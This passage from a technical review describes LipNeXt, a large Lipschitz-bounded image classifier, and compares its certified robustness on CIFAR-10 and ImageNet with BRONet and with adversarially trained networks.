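LipNeXt, from January 2026, is much larger than earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks. Previous methods used a lot of computation to keep weight matrices orthogonal. Hu and colleagues instead update each matrix by a small rotation, which they approximate with a few matrix multiplications, and correct the accumulated error once per epoch. They also replace convolutions with plain shifts of the image. The next table compares their CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 with those of BRONet, a strong network from 2025.

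| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |

At nearly the same size, LipNeXt is only slightly better than BRONet, so much of its lead comes from scale. But scaling LipNeXt up further without generated images raised clean accuracy while lowering certified accuracy.

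On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. Another, trained for an ℓ2 radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues made the layers four times as wide in tests on 400 of the classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%.

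These figures look much better than the ℓ∞ results, but the attacker is also weaker. An ℓ2 perturbation of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each colour value by only 0.65 brightness steps, so a certificate at this radius does not guarantee robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Altstidl and colleagues report an adversarially trained network at this ℓ2 radius, so we can't use their results to separate the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to the need for a proof. The closest figures are from De Bartolomeis and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks had about 85% clean accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 9/255 and 83% at 72/255. LipNeXt reaches 85.0% at a radius between those two, without generated pictures. The loss from needing a proof therefore seems close to zero, whereas COAP in De Bartolomeis and colleagues' study lost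 about 7 points at the smaller radius and 40 at the larger. But LipNeXt needed 256 million parameters and a newer training recipe, and an adversarially trained network with the same advantages might be considerably more accurate.
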